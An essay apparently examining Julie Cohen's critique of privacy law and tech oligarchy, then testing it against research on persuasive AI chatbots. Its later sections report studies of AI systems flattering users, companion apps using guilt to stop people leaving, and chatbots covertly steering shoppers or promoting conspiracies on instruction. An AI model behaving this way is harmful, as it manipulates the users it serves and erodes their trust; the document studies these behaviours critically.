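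Kapczynski also thinks Zuboff has the wrong ideal. Zuboff admires Apple for serving its customers instead of watching them, but Kapczynski finds little appeal in a world that such firms dominate. She is more concerned with monopoly and inequality. She expects the people who suffer most to be those such as disabled people who lose support because of an automated decision, rather than teenagers absorbed in Instagram.

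She also argues that companies use law to protect their position from voters, a point Cohen does not emphasise. They claim that data and trade secrets are property, and that a government that forces disclosure may therefore owe compensation. They describe selling data as protected speech and seek trade agreements that limit what national legislatures can change.

Kapczynski, one of the scholars who shaped the open access movement, includes herself in the criticism. She says the movement's ideas helped consolidate private power over information, or at least did too little to contest it. This self-criticism from a participant supports Cohen's claim about the prestige of openness.

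Every business depends on contract and property law, so dependence on law shows little by itself. The argument is stronger for rules that favour platforms in particular. Someone defamed in a reader's letter can sue the newspaper that printed it, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects a website that hosts the same words. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 and could change it.

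### What Cohen would change

In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy regulator, relied on consultations with industry and negotiated settlements with companies such as Google and Facebook. Cohen thought this left too much to the companies. She proposed more transparency, deliberate gaps between data systems, and limits on personalisation in public services. For example, a government could monitor Medicaid recipients' food purchases in real time and supervise their diets, but she thinks a liberal democracy should not do so, however precise the technology.

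*How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (Knight Institute, 2021) reviews the privacy bills of the previous Congress. Most would have given people rights over their data but let them sign those rights away by consenting. Cohen traces this approach to property law, which works tolerably well when two people negotiate over access to land. But a user choosing among preset options cannot change how data moves between companies, or stop them from inferring what the user declined to reveal. It is also unclear what withdrawing consent would mean once a company has trained a model on someone's data. In Europe, smaller companies have joined together to offer automated consent panels, and she calls the resulting consent a "fig leaf".

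Some scholars would give companies duties of loyalty and care towards their users, like those a trustee owes. Cohen replies that she trusts her desk chair not to collapse, but if it did, she would want to talk about manufacturing specifications, not her relationship with the manufacturer. She also has doubts about antitrust law, because forcing a dominant company to share data with competitors would spread personal information further unless privacy rules came with it.

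Cohen wants regulators to supervise design, the flow of data and effects at scale, roughly as they already supervise drugs, insurance and banking. The FTC is poorly equipped for this because it has little money, limited power to make rules and no authority over some telecoms services. In *The Regulatory State in the Information Age* (2016), she names three problems that industrial-era agencies handle badly: platforms that control access to several markets, more information than anyone can process, and harms that are still only probabilities.

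The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows why regulators need new skills. The cars' software recognised the official test and limited pollution only during the test, so regulators could learn little from laboratory measurements about how much the cars polluted on the road. But Cohen warns that the more technical forms of regulation now emerging are often opaque and easy for industry to capture.

Cohen's comparison with drugs has a drawback that she says little about. Drug approval takes years and favours companies that can afford large trials. The GDPR is less demanding, yet it already put small suppliers at a disadvantage. To justify a similar approval process for data practices, she would need to identify which ones are dangerous enough to warrant it.

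### AI legislation as a test

AI policy is a good test of Cohen's thesis, because companies have made the innovation argument openly and legislators have had to vote on it. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen (2025) quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the federal government, in which the company asked the government to protect people's freedoms from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". In the same document, OpenAI warned about Chinese competition and asked for federal policy to override state AI laws.

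In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had warned in 2012 that privacy rules would stall innovation, proposed the amendment. She wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians.

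In December 2025, President Trump tried again to curb state AI laws, with an executive order stating that American AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept legislating.

California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as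 the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

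All this counts against a strong version of Cohen's thesis. The innovation argument failed almost completely in the Senate, even when its supporters also invoked China, and it did not stop three large states from passing laws. It did influence the content of those laws. New York's revenue threshold spares start-ups, and California's law includes plans for a public computing cluster. Legislators evidently felt they had to show they were not harming innovation.

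The state laws also deal mainly with catastrophic accidents and misuse. They do not limit how companies collect personal data or use it to steer people, which is Cohen's subject. Her thesis fits the evidence better in that area. About twenty states had general privacy laws by 2025, but most of those laws rely on the notices and opt-outs that she criticises, and serious attempts at a national law stalled in 2022 and 2024.

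### Has Cohen changed her mind about the state?

Cohen's 2016 chapter describes companies using talk of innovation to keep regulators away. Her 2025 article describes bolder conduct by oligarchs. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, she defines oligarchy as the use of extreme wealth to gain and protect lasting personal advantage, and applies the term to men such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says she shows how such people can move beyond exploiting gaps in the rules to "remaking the rules by which they are governed".

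Cohen's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's project in the second Trump administration. It dismissed staff, ended programmes and gained access to the systems that handle federal payments and personal records. Cohen thinks its main purpose was to reorganise government for the benefit of the oligarchs, though many commentators saw an attempt to shrink it. She describes the state as "both hateful and necessary" to these men, who need it to be rich enough to pay them. Musk's SpaceX competes for defence contracts, and Thiel's company Palantir is working to combine the government's personal data in a single database.

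This partly revises her earlier account. She had always described an alliance between state and industry, so she never thought companies wanted no government at all. She now thinks their owners want to run parts of it. The language of innovation remains, in a more extreme form. She says the oligarchs see antitrust, privacy law and precautionary rules for AI as threats to "a brightly beckoning, data-driven future". Trump's executive order on AI fits her newer account better, since it used federal power to hold off other regulators.

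Cohen traces much of the oligarchs' independence to company law. Some founders hold shares with extra votes, so they can sell most of a company and still control it. In a conversation published by the Harvard Kennedy School, she says they rule their platforms "like petty despots". Antitrust law can't deal with this, she adds, because it "is not personal", so a court can break up a company and leave its owner's fortune intact.

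The explanation fits Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which give each ordinary share one vote. Cohen's list of leading oligarchs even includes Sundar Pichai, a hired chief executive whom Alphabet's founders have the votes to remove. DOGE also didn't last long as a central body. Musk fell out with Trump in June 2025, and in November the head of the federal personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed in that form. Cohen allows for some of this by calling her theory speculative and describing the oligarchs as rivals who may not let any one of them win.

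Cohen ends the article without a programme of reform, saying only that better tools "will need to be invented" or rediscovered in the history of other times and places. Most of her earlier proposals depend on stronger public regulators, but she now gives reasons to worry about who would control those regulators.

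## Does the account fit persuasive AI?

Cohen's article on oligarchs also describes the race to build ever more powerful AI systems as a bid to displace "messy humans" and their ethical commitments from important decisions. In only one sentence, she mentions Mark Zuckerberg's vision of a future in which personalised AI softens each person's experience of reality. That vision closely resembles the "rheostat" for ideas she described in 2013.

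Cohen discusses persuasive AI mainly in *Public Utility for What?* (2026), an article about the data that companies use to train generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Much of the data comes from platforms that reward posts for attracting attention, and it includes adverts, influencers' reviews and political campaigns. Cohen expects models trained on this material to "overweight the importance of persuasion" and to learn particular ways of persuading. She also says that companies that control large datasets can gain power through manipulation, because personalised systems shape what a society comes to know. She expects generative AI to accelerate this.

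Cohen says little about how a chatbot might change a user's mind. She mentions AI companions, which act as friends or partners, mainly to say that they struggle to recognise signs of suicide risk. Applying the concepts of modulation or limbic media to chatbots therefore goes beyond her claims.

### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own text.

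| | Ranked feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data going in | Clicks, viewing time, data from other apps | What the user types, and often memories of earlier chats |
| What the company optimises | Predicted reactions | Ratings of answers, success at tasks, sometimes time spent |
| Who sets the goal | The platform, with advertisers paying for placement | The developer, then any business or user who writes instructions |
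| What the user can see | The posts, but not the reasons for their order | The argument, but often not the instructions behind it |

A chatbot without memory adapts to its user only until the conversation ends, so it is at most a brief form of modulation. Memory brings it much closer to the definition. Since April 2025, OpenAI has let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and *Making AI Chatbots Safer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes companions that "remember" interactions and modulate their responses. People also tell chatbots things that a feed would have to infer, such as why they are unhappy in their marriage.

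Chatbots learn to flatter much as feeds learn to favour anger. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that praised users excessively. The company said it had begun rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, and that this weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. A feed learns each person's reactions separately, but these ratings changed a single model that everyone used.

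Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In the same study, participants who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted those answers more and rated them more highly. This is good evidence for extending Cohen's theory to persuasive AI, because people preferred the system that made them less open to another person's point of view.

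Companion services have a stronger motive to keep people talking, since many sell subscriptions to regular users. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, over a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments, these tactics kept people in the conversation, mostly through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. These findings fit the idea of limbic media well. Policymakers have concentrated on children, as in *AI Chatbots* (2026) from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, but the tactics also worked on adults.

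A chatbot can also pursue a different goal for each organisation that uses it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and models did both effectively. Participants trusted AI more after a model had promoted the conspiracy than after one had debunked it. But telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to mislead, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

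### Adverts and warnings

OpenAI began putting adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, as The New Republic reported. The company says it labels the adverts, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let them influence what the chatbot writes. Meta has gone further in combining chatbots with feeds. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the adverts and posts they see on its platforms, though not in the EU or the UK.

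An advert inside the answer itself could be much more powerful. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, instructed chatbots to steer shoppers towards sponsored products, and about 61% chose one. When the researchers labelled the products and warned people beforehand, 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The share fell to 40.7% when they told the chatbot to hide its intent. Shoppers valued their choices at least as much as people did when no chatbot had tried to persuade them.

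Warnings seem to work better in politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a simple label had little effect, but telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each.

People who know only that they are talking to a machine may even be easier to persuade. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

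Susser and colleagues argue that people can weigh an influence once they know about it. The political study supports this claim, but the shopping study fits better with Cohen's view that informing people does little to protect them. Perhaps the shoppers had less reason to resist because they wanted a recommendation anyway.

### Experiments on changing people's minds

The best evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a randomly assigned AI or human partner, and rated it again. They were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with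 an AI about a non-political topic.

AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3, even though they had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

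In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on donations.

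Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

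The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, so part of the gap may reflect how rarely they did. Chatbots face the same limit in real life because they cannot make anyone sit through a political argument.

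Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that there is little sign so far that AI persuasion has changed politics outside experiments. Older methods may also be good enough for many campaigns. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as a chatbot, and it is much easier to get people to watch a short video than to hold a conversation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, lists cases of extremists and state-linked groups using AI to deceive or recruit people, but the cases don't show how often these attempts succeed.

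### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

If modulation works as Cohen describes, a system should steer people better when it knows more about them. An early experiment by Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Riccardo Gallotti and Robert West (2025) suggested that it does. They had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents details such as the participant's age, education and political party. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner when it had those details, but had no clear advantage without them.

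*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study also led by Hackenburg, involved nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Personalisation added less than one point on average, while holding a conversation instead of showing people a 200-word message added about three. Special training for persuasion and better instructions also mattered more than personalisation. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) similarly expects political campaigns to benefit more from producing large volumes of plausible information than from psychological profiles.

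The larger study is more convincing, and it counts against the idea that AI's persuasive power comes from detailed surveillance. But the models in these experiments had only brief profiles of people. An AI companion that has talked to someone every night for two years has far more information about them, and nobody has yet shown how much more persuasive that makes it.

### What the experiments mean for Cohen's theory

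On a strong reading, modulation can remake what people want through constant, barely noticeable steering. The eight-week experiment is the most direct test of that idea in chatbots, and it found almost no effect. People shifted much more when a chatbot openly argued with them. Similarly, the chatbot in the shopping experiment sold less when it hid its intent.

However, the covert chatbot argued against what people already believed, whereas Cohen says modulation nudges inclinations they already have. A fairer test would give some people a chatbot that quietly agrees with them for several months, then measure how well they understand opposing views and whether they still seek them out. The findings on flattery suggest that agreeing with people may steer them more effectively than arguing with them, though those findings concern personal quarrels rather than politics.

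The results make it harder to extend the limbic account to all chatbots, because the AI that beat the debaters used facts, or at least claims that looked like facts. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect. A chatbot that makes 37 checkable claims in 14 minutes fits that definition only loosely, because nobody could check them all in that time. The limbic account better describes companion chatbots that use guilt to stop people leaving.

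Studies of single opinions also miss much of what worries Cohen. Someone could keep the same view on taxes while losing the habit of reading newspapers or asking friends for advice. If one popular model gave everybody the same slant, an experiment that compared its users with one another would not detect it. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election if most voters moved in the same direction, though the effects of rival chatbots might cancel out.

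Some of Cohen's claims about AI are testable. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with promotional material and one without, and compare how much persuasion appears in their answers. They could also switch memory on for a random half of an AI companion's users and compare the range of people and ideas each group encounters over time. Her broader claim that citizens lose the desire to govern themselves is harder to test, because there may soon be few people who don't use these systems to serve as a comparison. No experiment can settle how much independence a citizen ought to have, because that is a question of values.

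### Would a ban on manipulative AI help?

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second rule covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover.

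The ban covers groups as well as individuals, and distorting behaviour can be enough to break it even if the company did not intend to. According to the Act's preamble, harm can also build up over time. An AI companion that pressured a lonely user into spending their savings could well be illegal.

But a regulator would still have to connect a technique to a decision, and the decision to a harm. The harm that concerns Cohen doesn't have that structure. If millions of people gradually hear less disagreement from agreeable chatbots, there may be no particular decision that any of them would have made differently. Under the preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is also not harmful manipulation in itself, so most adverts in chatbots would probably be allowed.

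Another part of the EU's system, a voluntary code of practice published in 2025, comes closer. It asks developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", including influence on large populations. Meta declined to sign it. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, but Tomaino's results suggest that this could make people argue with them less. It would be more useful, at least in politics, to disclose what a business has told the chatbot to promote.

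Critics of proposals to restrict chatbots in the United States have used the arguments Cohen described in her work on the surveillance-innovation complex. Huddleston, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that banning chatbots would have worrying consequences for innovation and speech. That is a reasonable objection to a complete ban, since the same models that can promote conspiracy theories can also debunk them. It is a much weaker objection to a rule requiring chatbots to disclose who is paying for their advice.

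Cohen thinks the AI Act gives too little attention to training data. She would make companies disclose where their data comes from and how they organise it, and she compares the most harmful data practices to toxic chemicals that regulators remove from supply chains. She doubts that adjusting a model after its initial training can fix the underlying problem, but the evidence on persuasion suggests otherwise. Costello and colleagues made models much less misleading just by telling them to be accurate, and a model trained on cleaner data could still argue for whatever a campaign instructed it to. Regulators who want to limit persuasion would therefore do better to start with the instructions models are given and who is allowed to write them.
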